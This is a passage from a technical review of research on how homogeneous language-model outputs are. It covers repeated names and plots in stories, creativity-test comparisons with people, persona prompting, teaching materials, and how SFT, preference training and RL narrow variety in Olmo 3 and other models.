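Models' stories also resemble one another in plot structure and grammar. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025) found one basic plot structure in stories that GPT-4o mini wrote for different countries. Guo, Shang and Clavel (2025), in *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models*, compared the sentence structures in stories by six models of about 7 billion parameters with those in human Reddit stories. At least 99% of the models' structures fell within the human range, but the models covered only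 35% to 75% of the structures that people used. Post-trained versions had larger vocabularies but less varied grammar than their base models. Telling the models to "be as creative as possible" changed almost nothing. Guo and colleagues generated one story per prompt, so they measured each model's range across many stories. Their temperature setting of 0.6 probably reduced that range.

### Elias and the lighthouse

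Some repetition appears when the prompt gives no premise. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four models for 20,000 stories with requests such as "Write a story". At least one of 11 words, three of them names, appeared in 88.3% of the stories. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2%, "keeper" in 48.1% and "Elias" in 26.5%.

Lighthouses were common in all the models' stories, but the most common name differed from model to model. The table shows uses per million words, with 272,600 human stories from Reddit for comparison.

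| Word | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4 Mini | Olmo 3 7B Think | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 9 | 10,752 | 899 | 893 | 1.3 |
| Mara | 48 | 0.5 | 10,718 | 85 | 2.8 |
| Elara | 3 | 153 | 110 | 6,626 | 0.03 |
| Lighthouse | 9,012 | 3,868 | 1,328 | 1,959 | 3.0 |

The human column is an imperfect baseline because the writers were responding to specific premises, few of which called for a lighthouse. Nobody has asked a large group of people simply to write a story. Still, only 0.09% of the human stories mention a lighthouse, and it is hard to believe that half of any group would choose one.

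Names repeat under more detailed prompts too. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, had 20 models write stories in four languages around sets of five pictures or words. Two characters drawn at random from one model's stories shared a name 7.3% of the time, about as often as if the model had picked evenly from 14 names. The popularity of names among real people does not explain this repetition. In French, Leo accounted for 16.6% of the characters but only 0.7% of births. *The Ghost Couple* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 named a software developer Marcus Chen in all 100 trials.

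Telling the models to avoid clichéd names did not help. Banning each model's 20 most common names reduced the collision probability to about 1.6%, but the models began to overuse other names, such as Hemlock and Fitzwilliam. In English, the share of characters with a real first name fell from 52% to 20%. It worked better to have the model write the story with blanks for the names and then propose five sets of names. A program chose among the sets, keeping count of the names already used. This cut the collision probability to 0.4% and kept most of the real names, so the models could supply other plausible names.

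### Tracing the pattern to training data

Olmo 3's developers published its training data, which let Hamilton and Mimno look for the source of the lighthouse stories. The 11 words were rare in the web text used to train the base model. They were more common in the post-training data, where 3,053 of 78,958 stories contained at least one. The share rose from 3.0% in the SFT data to 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data.

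The evidence does not fully support Mozo Quesada and colleagues' description of this as an end-to-end attribution of the pattern to its source. The 11 words include "baker" and "mayor", so many of the 3,053 stories may have neither a character named Elias nor a lighthouse. Hamilton and Mimno themselves point out that frequency alone does not explain the pattern either. "Elara" is about 60 times as common in Olmo 3's own stories as in the fiction it saw during post-training, and "lighthouse" is almost 200 times as common.

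Preference training could produce increases of that size. Under the formula for its ideal result, a story whose reward is about 4β higher than its rivals' becomes about 60 times as likely relative to them. Hamilton and Mimno suggest that lighthouse stories might have such an advantage because many of the other post-training stories contain copyrighted characters or adult content, and training may steer the model away from both, but they did not test this. A direct test would be to remove the 3,053 stories, repeat the post-training and check whether the model still writes about a lighthouse keeper named Elias.

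## Creativity tests, ideas and teaching materials

Stories are hard to compare because a reader must first decide which features count. Responses to psychologists' creativity tests are easier to compare because the tests have short, fixed formats. Wenger and Kenett (2026), in *Large language models are homogeneously creative*, gave people and models three such tests. In the alternative uses task, test-takers list creative uses for an everyday object, such as a fork or a hammer. In forward flow, they start from a word such as "candle" and give the next word that comes to mind, then the next, up to 20. In the divergent association task, they name ten nouns that are as unrelated to each other as possible.

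For their 2025 preprint, *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett recruited 114 people online and kept the answers of 102, dropping those who finished suspiciously fast or failed attention checks. They tested 22 models, but the main comparison used seven, each from a different developer, in case models from one company resembled each other. They scored each test for originality and variety. Originality is how far a participant's answers are in meaning from the prompt or from one another. To measure variety, they used an embedding model to turn everything a participant wrote for one prompt into a single vector, then took the average cosine distance between different participants' vectors.

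| Test | Originality, people | Originality, models | Distance between people | Distance between models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative uses | 0.696 | 0.711 | 0.738 | 0.459 |
| Forward flow | 0.637 | 0.603 | 0.835 | 0.534 |
| Divergent association | 0.753 | 0.801 | 0.819 | 0.665 |

The models were slightly more original than people on two of the three tests, but their answers were more similar to each other than people's answers were on all three. For example, if all seven models suggest hanging up forks as a wind chime, each answer scores as original because its meaning is far from cutlery, but the distance between the answers is zero.

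Huang, Liu and Yang (2026) reviewed comparisons of models and people on creativity tests in *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*. Models beat the average person in most comparisons, but the most creative people still did better than the models. *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* (2025) reports that all 14 models it tested beat the average person on the alternative uses test, but only 0.28% of their answers reached the top tenth of human scores.

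Some of the gap in variety comes from the form of the answers. When Wenger and Kenett kept only one-word uses, the gap in distance fell from 0.28 to 0.14 (0.850 for people and 0.708 for models), though this filter also discards more elaborate ideas. Telling the models to be bold and original, with a promise of $200 for the highest score, raised the distance between them from 0.459 to 0.576. Telling them to be bland and unoriginal also raised it, to 0.492, so part of the gain may come from changing the usual instructions at all. Using models from different companies seems to add little variety, since five of Meta's Llama models were about as far apart as the unrelated models (0.441 against 0.445).

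Later models appear to be more alike. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) took one answer to each prompt from 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. On alternative uses, the average distance between models from different developers fell from about 0.50 among the earliest to below 0.40 among the latest. On requests from Infinity-Chat, it fell only from about 0.34 to 0.32. With one answer per model, we can't tell whether the distance fell because the models' typical answers moved closer together or because each model became more repetitive.

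### What counts as a group of models

Researchers build the model's side of these comparisons in different ways, and each suits a different question.

| Source of the answers | What varies between answers | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Many samples from one model | The random draw | How varied are the answers that one assistant gives its users? |
| One sample from each of many models | The model and the random draw | Do separately trained models vary as much as separate people? |
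| One model with many personas | The description in the prompt and the random draw | Could a model replace a group of people? |

*One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) used one of the few experiments that measured both one person's repeated answers and the answers of different people. Participants chose twice which of 88 colours they associated with each of 199 words. One person's two choices were generally closer to each other than the choices of different people were.

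Repeated samples from one model with one prompt cannot reproduce this pattern, because they all come from the same distribution. Two samples assigned to one imaginary person differ as much, on average, as two assigned to different people, and raising the temperature increases both differences equally. Personas could make the imaginary people differ more from one another, but Murthy and colleagues found that neither temperatures of up to 2 nor demographic personas brought any of ten small open models near human diversity. Models with preference training generally did worse than their counterparts without it.

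One answer from each of many models is therefore the closest match for a group of people who each answer once. The match is still imperfect because there are few developers and their training data overlap.

### Simulating 644 writers

In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) tested whether personas could replace a particular group. They had 644 people write metaphors for four experiences, such as the most boring class they had ever sat through. About half were native English speakers, and the rest had 34 native languages between them. Some wrote alone, some first saw five metaphors from GPT-4o, and some saw suggested explanations for their metaphor after writing it.

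Dong and Yakura then built a persona from each writer's age, education, income, native language, politics and other details. Three models did the same metaphor task while playing each persona. The table shows the metaphors' average similarity to the centre of their pool, so lower figures mean more variety.

| Pool | Similarity to the centre |
|---|---|
| People alone, non-native speakers | 0.40 |
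| People alone, native speakers | 0.42 |
| People given AI explanations | 0.41–0.43 |
| People given AI metaphors | 0.45–0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with personas | 0.56 |
| Qwen3.5-27B with personas | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o mini with personas | 0.70 |

In a large pool, the square of this figure is roughly the average similarity between two metaphors, about 0.17 for people writing alone and 0.31 for Claude. Every simulated pool was less varied than every human pool, including the one from people who had received AI metaphors. Claude's pool was the most varied of the three simulated pools, with 75.3% of the diversity of the pool from people writing alone.

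Dong and Yakura then tried to make the models' output more varied. They had the personas of non-native speakers write in their own languages and translate the result, which reduced similarity, but only to 0.53 for Claude. Raising the temperature reduced similarity to about 0.50, where it levelled off. Only GPT-4o mini at a temperature of 2 went lower, and 14.3% of the words it produced at that setting were gibberish.

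Individual writers have a reason to accept the AI suggestions, even though the suggestions make the group's metaphors more alike, because they can improve each writer's ratings. A separate group of 351 people rated the human writers' metaphors on 100-point scales without knowing which had involved AI. With the suggestions, native speakers' metaphors scored 4.8 points higher for novelty and surprise, and 3.1 points higher for aptness and explanation. Non-native speakers' metaphors gained 3.7 points for aptness and explanation but had no clear gain in novelty. The weakest metaphors improved the most.

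People who received only explanations wrote metaphors that stayed nearly as varied, but the explanations made their complete answers more alike. The raters did not see the simulated metaphors, so the experiment does not compare the quality of simulated and human metaphors.

### Personas that matched human variety

Personas were more successful in a test of product ideas. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, asked 99 people for ten ideas each for fitness products, one at a time. GPT-4o did the same in 99 separate conversations and could see its earlier ideas from the same conversation. An AI model sorted every idea by type of fitness, psychological need and form of product, with 810 possible combinations.

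The people's ideas covered 208 combinations and GPT-4o's covered 89. Giving GPT-4o the persona of a fitness entrepreneur in each conversation raised its count to 164. Using personas such as an award-winning ink chemist, drawn at random from a public collection, raised it to 208, the same as the people's.

The original gap arose because separate GPT-4o conversations began with similar ideas. Ten people's first ideas covered an average of 9.0 combinations, compared with 6.0 for ten ordinary GPT-4o conversations and 9.5 for ten with random personas. Within a list, people and GPT-4o without a persona added new categories at almost the same rate, about one per idea. First ideas were even more alike in a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Across ten conversations, they covered 4.2 separate categories, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o and 14.3 for people.

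Random personas made each list narrower, because the model stayed close to the persona's interests. To counter this, Deng and colleagues told the model to draft ten short titles, make them bolder and more distinct, and then expand them. With both personas and these instructions, 83 of the model's lists covered 240 combinations, compared with 196 for 83 people. Another 83 people, who also drafted and revised their ideas, covered 184. However, these people had to make each idea different from its first version, while the model had to make its ideas different from one another. The gain from revising was smaller when the model gave its ideas one at a time. Deng and colleagues did not test whether the ideas were good.

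The choice of measure may explain part of the disagreement with Dong and Yakura. Embeddings can exaggerate the difference between people and models, as the metaphors about time suggested. Deng and colleagues found that a model's ideas for a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope had a similarity of 0.71, while two people's suggestions to eat more fruit had a similarity of 0.37. But their conditions ranked the same when they used embeddings, so the measure probably doesn't explain all of the disagreement.

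The personas probably mattered too. A model can infer little about the dullest class someone attended from their age and income, but it can use an unusual job or hobby to come up with a product. Deng and colleagues also used personas that had no connection to the people in their experiment. Their study showed that a model can produce as many kinds of idea as a group, which is easier than reproducing that group's ideas.

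Moon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Homogeneity*, also found that the choice of personas matters. They had a model repeatedly rewrite personas and kept those that differed most in meaning from the others. With these personas, a Gemma 4 model's alternative uses were 78.8% more diverse than with the plain prompt, and 98.5% of the answers were valid. They compared these results with those from other prompts but not with people's answers.

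### Maths problems and comments on essays

Variety is useful in teaching because different exercises call for different kinds of thinking. Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, compared the output of six models with 1,477 maths problems from a published US curriculum and 3,021 comments that 61 teachers wrote on students' essays. Before measuring variety, they removed unusable output, such as problems that did not give enough information to be solved.

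One of their measures, Self-BLEU, is the average overlap in words and short phrases between pairs of texts. With a plain prompt, every model's answers were more alike than the human answers on both Self-BLEU and embedding similarity. Tan and colleagues then tried two prompts that each asked for 20 answers at once. One, verbalized sampling, also asked for a probability with each answer, and the other asked for answers reflecting "diverse instructional values". Together, these prompts cut the average Self-BLEU of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash by 33.6% and their embedding similarity by 28.0%. The table shows the maths results.

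| Maths problems | Self-BLEU | Embedding similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 0.394 | 0.347 |
| GPT-5.2, plain prompt | 0.852 | 0.651 |
| GPT-5.2, verbalized sampling | 0.516 | 0.391 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, plain prompt | 0.803 | 0.536 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, verbalized sampling | 0.462 | 0.342 |

Tan and colleagues write that answers from GPT-5.2 and Gemini remained 66.2% more alike than human answers by Self-BLEU and 27.3% more alike by embedding similarity. Their detailed results suggest that these figures are averages for all six models. The same calculation for GPT-5.2 and Gemini alone gives about 27% and 18%.

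Gemini's maths problems were as varied as the human ones on embedding similarity, but they may not have asked students to do equally varied work. About 49% of the human problems asked for a calculation, compared with 81% of the models' problems under the plain prompt and 64% under the diversity prompts. Problems that asked students to analyse someone's reasoning or connect two representations stayed rare. Tan and colleagues report these shares for groups of models, not for Gemini alone. A model can lower its similarity scores by changing the numbers and the setting while still asking for a calculation. When Tan and colleagues replaced names and numbers with labels, 25% to 51% of the two models' improvement in Self-BLEU on maths disappeared.

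The essay comments followed a similar pattern, with mechanical corrections appearing in 48% of teachers' comments and 73% of the models' under the plain prompt. Teachers more often asked students to interpret an idea, connect parts of the essay or judge their own writing. Diversity prompts only slightly reduced the models' share of mechanical corrections.

The teachers are a better human baseline than the curriculum because they were separate people. Curriculum writers presumably plan each unit as a whole and avoid repeating themselves, while a model given the plain prompt writes each problem without seeing the others.

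Training two smaller models on the human examples did not solve the problem. Calculations and constructions, such as drawing a graph, still made up 96% of their maths problems. After supervised fine-tuning, 41.5% of their essay comments contained questions, compared with 27% of the teachers' comments, and many of these questions were stock phrases such as "Why is this relevant?"

### Counting only good answers

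Whether a study finds that post-training reduces creativity depends partly on how it treats bad answers. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) had base and post-trained Llama models write programs for 108 open-ended tasks, with 32 attempts at each. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned a result on every test input. Two valid programs counted as the same if they always returned the same results. One version of the diversity score is the number of different valid programs divided by the number of attempts.

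Suppose a base model and an assistant each write 32 programs. Eight of the base model's programs work, and 7 of those are distinct, while 28 of the assistant's work, and 14 of those are distinct. As a share of all 32 programs, the base model scores 7/32, or 0.22, and the assistant scores 14/32, or 0.44. But the base model scores higher if only working programs are counted, because 88% of its working programs are distinct, compared with 50% of the assistant's.

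Shypula and colleagues also tested 100 creative writing prompts and had an AI judge rate quality and similarity. The table shows the effect of post-training in standard deviations. A positive number means the models with more post-training were more diverse.

| Comparison | Diversity, ignoring quality | Diversity, counting quality |
|---|---|---|
| Programs: base to post-trained | −1.53 | +1.34 |
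| Programs: SFT to preference-trained | −1.86 | +0.77 |
| Stories: base to post-trained | −3.60 | +1.50 |
| Stories: SFT to preference-trained | −2.39 | +1.54 |

Post-training reduced diversity in every comparison that ignored quality and increased it in every comparison that counted quality. Among valid programs, those from the preference-trained models were more repetitive than those from the SFT models. The preference-trained models were still more diverse overall because many more of their programs were valid.

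The size of the effect depends on how the score combines quality and variety. For stories, Shypula and colleagues multiplied the difference between two texts by the quality of each, with all three values on a scale from 0 to 1. Two stories with a quality of 0.8 each and a difference of 0.3 score 0.19, while two with a quality of 0.4 each and a difference of 0.9 score 0.14. Another formula might favour the more varied pair.

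These results are consistent with those of West and Potts, whose base model wrote the most original poems but not the most pleasant. A post-trained model will usually be better for getting many usable answers from a fixed number of attempts, but a model with less post-training may offer more variety to someone who can easily discard failures and keep sampling. Shypula and colleagues had no human programs or stories for comparison, so their study cannot show which kind of model comes closer to human variety.

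## Where variety is lost in training: the Olmo 3 models

Karouzos and colleagues studied Olmo 3 to find which step of post-training made the answers more alike. Comparing only the base model with the finished assistant cannot show this, but Olmo 3's developers released a version of the model after each step. The researchers tested 13 versions with 7 billion parameters: the base model and 12 models made from it by three post-training routes.

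The Think route produces a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. Its supervised fine-tuning (SFT) examples came from two AI models with related training, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct route produces a model that answers directly. It starts from the Think model after SFT and adds a second round of SFT, on 2.2 million examples from several sources, before its own preference training and reinforcement learning. For the six RL-Zero models, the developers skipped SFT and preference training and applied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards directly to the base model, using different rewards for maths, code, following instructions and general tasks.

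Karouzos and colleagues used 15 test tasks, including summaries, programs, maths problems, stories and questions about values. Most tasks had 500 prompts. For each prompt, they sampled 16 answers, removed any reasoning text and measured the average embedding distance between the answers.

The study compares the models with the base model, not with people. Nobody collected 16 human answers to these prompts, so a model that keeps 38% of the base model's variety might still be more varied than people on some tasks. All the models ran at a temperature of 0.6, although the developers recommend 1.0 for the base model. At its recommended settings, the base model's average distance was 0.368 instead of 0.323, so the study slightly understates the losses.

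### How much each stage removed

The percentages below are shares of the base model's embedding distance, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Route | SFT | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7% | 93% |

Nearly all of Think's loss of variety came in SFT. Instruct started from a Think model that had already lost 62%, and a second round of SFT brought back about 24 percentage points, leaving a net loss of 38%. After that round, Instruct's answers were more varied than that Think model's on 13 of the 15 tasks.

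Karouzos and colleagues attribute the recovery to the wider range of sources, and advise developers who want variety not to take example answers from only one or two models. This is plausible, but the new examples also left out the reasoning text and added tasks such as calling software functions, and no experiment changed only the number of sources. The recovery shows that further training can partly reverse the narrowing from SFT, but not whether the second round restored variety the model still had or taught it new answers.

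Preference training then took 23 points from Instruct, about as much as the second round of SFT had restored, but only 4 from Think. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that when a model's output is already narrow, both the better and the worse answer in each training pair resemble what it would write anyway, so this stage has little to change. How much a stage reduces variety therefore depends on the stages before it, and a result from one family of models may not carry over to another, such as Tulu 3.

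Both training routes left the models with about a third of the base model's variety. The average Vendi score fell from about 3.4 to 1.8, out of a possible 16.

One of the largest losses was on PRISM, a set of questions about values and contested topics, where Think lost 78%. But answers that are close in embedding distance can still disagree, so Karouzos and colleagues also used a classifier that predicts whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. A score above 1 means that contradictions outweigh agreement. The base model scored 1.09, Think 1.04 and Instruct 0.95. Contradictions still slightly outweighed agreement among Think's answers, but this could reflect simple inconsistency rather than a range of opinions.

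### New words for the same story

Think's stories varied far more in wording than the base model's, but they were much more similar to one another in meaning.

The word measure counts the distinct words and phrases of up to five words across all 16 stories, then divides that count by the number expected from random draws from the model's vocabulary. If one story says "The old man relit the lamp" and another says "An elderly keeper got his light working again", the second sentence adds as much to the count as a sentence about a new event would, because the two share no words. An embedding model places them close together because they describe the same event.

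A model's word score also falls when it repeats itself within a story, for example by writing one sentence ten times, even if its 16 stories have 16 different plots. Base models often do this at low temperatures, which probably explains part of the base model's low word score. When Karouzos and colleagues ran the base model at its recommended settings, its word score on stories rose from 0.23 to 0.36, while the distance in meaning rose only from 0.54 to 0.59.

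Think also wrote better stories than the base model, with an AI judge preferring them in 97% of comparisons. The RL-Zero models kept all of the base model's variety on stories, but their stories were no better than the base model's, as the judge preferred them only about half the time.

### Fewer mistakes, or fewer right answers?

Wrong answers add to variety, as the programs in Shypula and colleagues' study showed. A model that makes fewer mistakes will therefore seem narrower even if it knows as many correct solutions as before. Karouzos and colleagues separated the two effects on six tasks that a program can check. They measured the distance between all 16 answers and then the distance between the correct ones only. The share of the loss that is real narrowing is

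(fall in distance among correct answers) / (fall in distance among all answers)

IFEval, for example, tests whether a model follows instructions such as a word limit. Between the base model and Think, the distance fell from 0.349 to 0.196 among all answers and from 0.333 to 0.187 among correct ones. The drop among correct answers (0.146) was 95% of the drop among all answers (0.153).

That is higher than the 83.4% that Karouzos and colleagues state for IFEval. Their stated shares are lower than their average distances imply on other tasks as well:

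| Task | Stated share | Think, from the averages | Instruct, from the averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 83.4% | 95% | 91% |
| Three sets of maths problems | 57–64% | 70–71% | 60–70% |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 38% | 65% | 62% |

The discrepancy is largest for MBPP, where it changes the conclusion. The stated 38% would mean that most of the lost variety was in mistakes, while 62% or 65% would mean that most of it was in working programs. Based on the averages, the removal of errors accounts for the same 38% of the loss in Instruct (100 − 62), so the paper may have swapped the two parts. On IFEval, nearly all the loss is real narrowing by either calculation.

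Both versions need at least two correct answers to a problem to measure the distance between them, so the base model's average leaves out many of the harder problems that the trained models could solve. This weakness is greatest on HumanEval, another programming test, where Karouzos and colleagues put real narrowing below 10%. They give the base model's accuracy there as 1.6% in one set of results and 18% in another, and at either rate it wrote too few working programs to be a good standard for comparison.

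Narrowing among correct answers is a practical drawback, because people often run a model several times and take the most common answer. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, this majority vote raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, but raised Think's by only 0.4 points. Think was already right 93% of the time, so it had little room to improve. A fairer test compares two models that were each right about 49% of the time on a set of algebra problems. Voting added 15 points for the RL-Zero model trained on maths but 7 for Think with its reasoning switched off, whose correct answers were only about half as far apart as the RL-Zero model's.

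### Rewards for correct answers

On GSM8K, Instruct's reinforcement stage removed 37% of the base model's variety, about three times as much as on any other task. This suggests that rewarding correct answers may reduce variety, although RL-Zero's 93% seems to suggest that it does little harm.

| Instruct on GSM8K | Accuracy | Distance, all answers | Distance, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 52% | 0.172 | 0.135 |
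| After SFT | 73% | 0.105 | 0.098 |
| After preference training | 77% | 0.141 | 0.137 |
| After reinforcement learning | 80% | 0.078 | 0.074 |

Preference training raised the variety of Instruct's correct solutions back to the base model's level. Reinforcement learning then cut it by almost half while raising accuracy by three points. Removing mistakes cannot explain this loss, because the variety fell among correct solutions.

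The RL-Zero models lost less variety partly because the training changed them less. Their accuracy on GSM8K was between 50% and 61%, close to the base model's. The average of 93% also includes tasks such as stories, which the rewards did not cover. Where the rewards changed a model's behaviour, variety sometimes fell sharply. On Alpaca, a collection of everyday requests, the RL-Zero model with general rewards kept only 49% of the base model's variety, and an AI judge preferred its answers to the base model's 77% of the time. The model with maths rewards kept 97%, and the judge preferred its answers only slightly more than half the time.

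One RL-Zero model improved greatly without losing overall variety. After longer training on code, it solved 66.5% of HumanEval problems, and the distance among all its programs rose slightly, from 0.411 to 0.439. Its correct programs were more alike than the base model's (distances of 0.071 and 0.123), but the base model had few correct programs to compare.

In the Think route, reinforcement learning raised variety by 4 points on average, mostly on code and summaries. Karouzos and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that Think was already so narrow that this training could only lead it to rediscover other answers. The Olmo 3 results therefore support only the conclusion that outcome rewards can narrow a model's correct answers a great deal, and that the amount depends on the task and on the model's state when the training begins.

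Other researchers have studied this kind of training mainly through pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. In a typical result from *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning raised the share of problems that Qwen3-14B solved at the first attempt by 2.1 percentage points, but lowered the share it solved within 64 attempts from 66.7% to 63.3%. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) describes an earlier study by Yue and colleagues, in which the base model also overtook the trained one as the number of attempts grew.

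Pass@k measures variety only indirectly, because a model that always solves a problem by one method scores as well as a model that can use five. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) measures variety directly with ModeBench, a set of problems for which a program can check whether a solution is correct and identify which solution it is, so wording doesn't affect the count. Training with rewards for correctness substantially reduced the variety of correct solutions at three model sizes and under two training algorithms. This is better evidence of real narrowing than embedding distance.

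Such losses may come from training too long on problems that a model can already solve. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) points out that a model that solves a problem once in a few attempts would almost certainly solve it in 256. More training on that problem can add little to pass@256, but still makes the solution that the model already produces most often more likely. When the researchers trained only on problems that the model had not yet solved, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. This result also counts against the conclusion in *What Broke & Why* that reinforcement learning enables a model to solve essentially no new problems. That conclusion may be true of the one model tested there, but not of reinforcement learning in general.

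A model can miss a solution because it never starts on a valid method, or because it starts and then goes wrong. Where it fails determines whether the solution is lost or only out of reach. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) separates these failures in two series of Qwen2.5 models. If most of the narrowing happens at the start, as the title indicates, a model could still use a neglected method once something got it started.

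Developers can also help preserve variety by mixing a model's earlier solutions back into training. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) does this with varied correct solutions from the base model, and the model lost fewer correct methods on six sets of maths problems. The ModeBench researchers also replayed solutions and report gains in both accuracy and variety.

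### What the training objective asks for

Some of the narrowing may be exactly what the training asks for. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, studied reinforcement learning with a penalty, β times the KL divergence, for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this training. It ideally arrives at the same distribution as preference training, and for two answers A and B the formula gives

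π\*(A) / π\*(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] · exp( (r_A − r_B) / β )

After training, the ratio of the two probabilities equals their ratio in the reference model multiplied by a factor that depends on the difference in reward.

When the penalty is weak, even a slight difference in reward makes the higher-reward answer far more likely. GX-Chen and colleagues give β = 0.001 as a common setting. At that setting, if two answers start out equally likely and one gets 0.1 more reward, it ends up e¹⁰⁰ (about 2.7 × 10⁴³) times as likely as the other. Raters' liking for familiar text could easily create a gap of 0.1 between two equally good answers.

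When rewards are equal, as they are for correct solutions that a program checks, the second factor is 1 and the ratio doesn't change. If one correct method is 15 times as likely as another in the reference model, it is still 15 times as likely in the ideal result, whatever the value of β. The objective keeps any imbalance that earlier stages left among correct answers but doesn't add to it, so the paper's title is a little strong here.

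*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to prove that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. The two results are compatible because they rest on different definitions of collapse. The proof shows that every answer the reference model could give keeps a probability above zero. An answer e¹⁰⁰ times less likely than another still meets that condition, but in practice it will never be sampled.

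None of this fully describes Olmo 3, whose reinforcement stage had no KL penalty. Without one, every mix of correct answers earns the full reward, so the objective does not favour any particular mix. The outcome depends on the path that training takes, and that path tends to favour answers that are already common. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A 30% of the time, by method B 10% of the time, and fails otherwise. The average reward is 0.4. In the simplest version of this training, each kind of answer has one adjustable score, and a training step changes it in proportion to

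p · (r − average reward)

where p is the answer's probability and r its reward. Method A's score rises by 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 and method B's by 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. Both gain at the expense of failure, but A gains three times as much, and its lead grows. Real models adjust billions of shared parameters, so this is only a sketch, but it shows how equal rewards can produce a loss like the one on GSM8K.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also traces the collapse to the goal of maximizing average reward, and describes a KL penalty as merely opposing that pressure. This is a reason to doubt Karouzos and colleagues' suggestion that reinforcement learning without a KL penalty can partly reverse the narrowing from preference training. It reversed the narrowing slightly in Think, but Instruct's correct maths solutions became much more alike.

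GX-Chen and colleagues also use the formula to propose a remedy, which gives rare but good answers a bonus of β · log[π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)], where A is the most likely good answer in the batch and B is the rare one. With β = 0.1 and a ratio of 15, the bonus is 0.27, which makes both answers equally likely in the ideal result. They report that this increased quality and variety in language models and in models that design molecules. The method in *Expected Return* divides the reward for each outcome by the outcome's probability, which also makes a rare success count for more.

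Researchers disagree about how much the form of the penalty matters. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) attributes the fall in pass@k to the standard KL penalty. It reports that replacing this penalty with other measures of distance improved the model's results on maths and database queries, both on the first attempt and over many attempts. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the other common form of KL penalty, which many people expect to preserve variety, can still produce concentrated outputs, and they find that the strength of the penalty and the sizes of the rewards matter more. Both findings could hold, because the replacement penalties also require the model to keep training on samples from its starting version, much as the replay methods do.

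### Reasoning text and chat markers

Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether the format of the answers might contribute to the loss of variety. They gave the three Think models an empty reasoning section, so that the models went straight to the answer, and concluded that variety did not recover on any task.

That is a fair description of 12 of the 15 tasks, on which the finished Think model's average distance was 0.118 both with and without reasoning. But summaries became much more varied:

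| Summaries of | Base model | Think | Think without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 |
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 |
| BBC articles (XSum) | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 |

The summaries also became much worse. An AI judge preferred Think's summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles to the reference summaries in 98% of cases when Think reasoned first, and in 50% when it did not. Some of the added variety may therefore come from bad summaries. Karouzos and colleagues did not separately measure variety among the good ones.

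An empty reasoning section still leaves the model in its usual role as an assistant. Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, removed the chat template, the hidden markers that show where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. They gave five post-trained models the same requests with the full template and as plain text, at a temperature of 1. Variety was higher without the template in 41 of 45 comparisons. The table shows the average embedding distance between ten continuations of the same short story about everyday life.

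| Model | Full chat template | Plain request |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Tulu 3 8B, SFT only | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 0.26 | 0.37 |

The conversational format mattered more than the exact markers. Replacing the markers with meaningless ones, or with the plain words "user" and "assistant", increased variety only modestly. On most tasks, telling a model to be creative while keeping the template increased variety less than removing the template did. In one test on the same kind of story, the instruction raised the distance from 0.20 to 0.23, while a plain request without the template raised it to 0.38.

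The parameters are the same with and without the template, so these models could still produce more varied text than they normally do. That weakens the case that post-training erased that variety. However, the model is a worse assistant without the template. Yun and colleagues had models write up to 32 answers to each of 805 requests, and a reward model chose the best. The best answer was consistently better with the template, so the extra variety without it did not make up for the lower quality of each attempt.

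Removing the template might help because the markers restrict the model directly, or because a plain request is unlike anything in its post-training, so the model behaves more as it did before that stage. Yun and colleagues trained versions of a small Llama model with and without chat markers, which helps separate these explanations.

| Format in training | Format in use | Correct on GSM8K | Distance, everyday stories | Distance, WritingPrompts |
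|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 39.4% | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Chat | Plain | 23.9% | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Plain | Plain | 43.6% | 0.40 | 0.53 |

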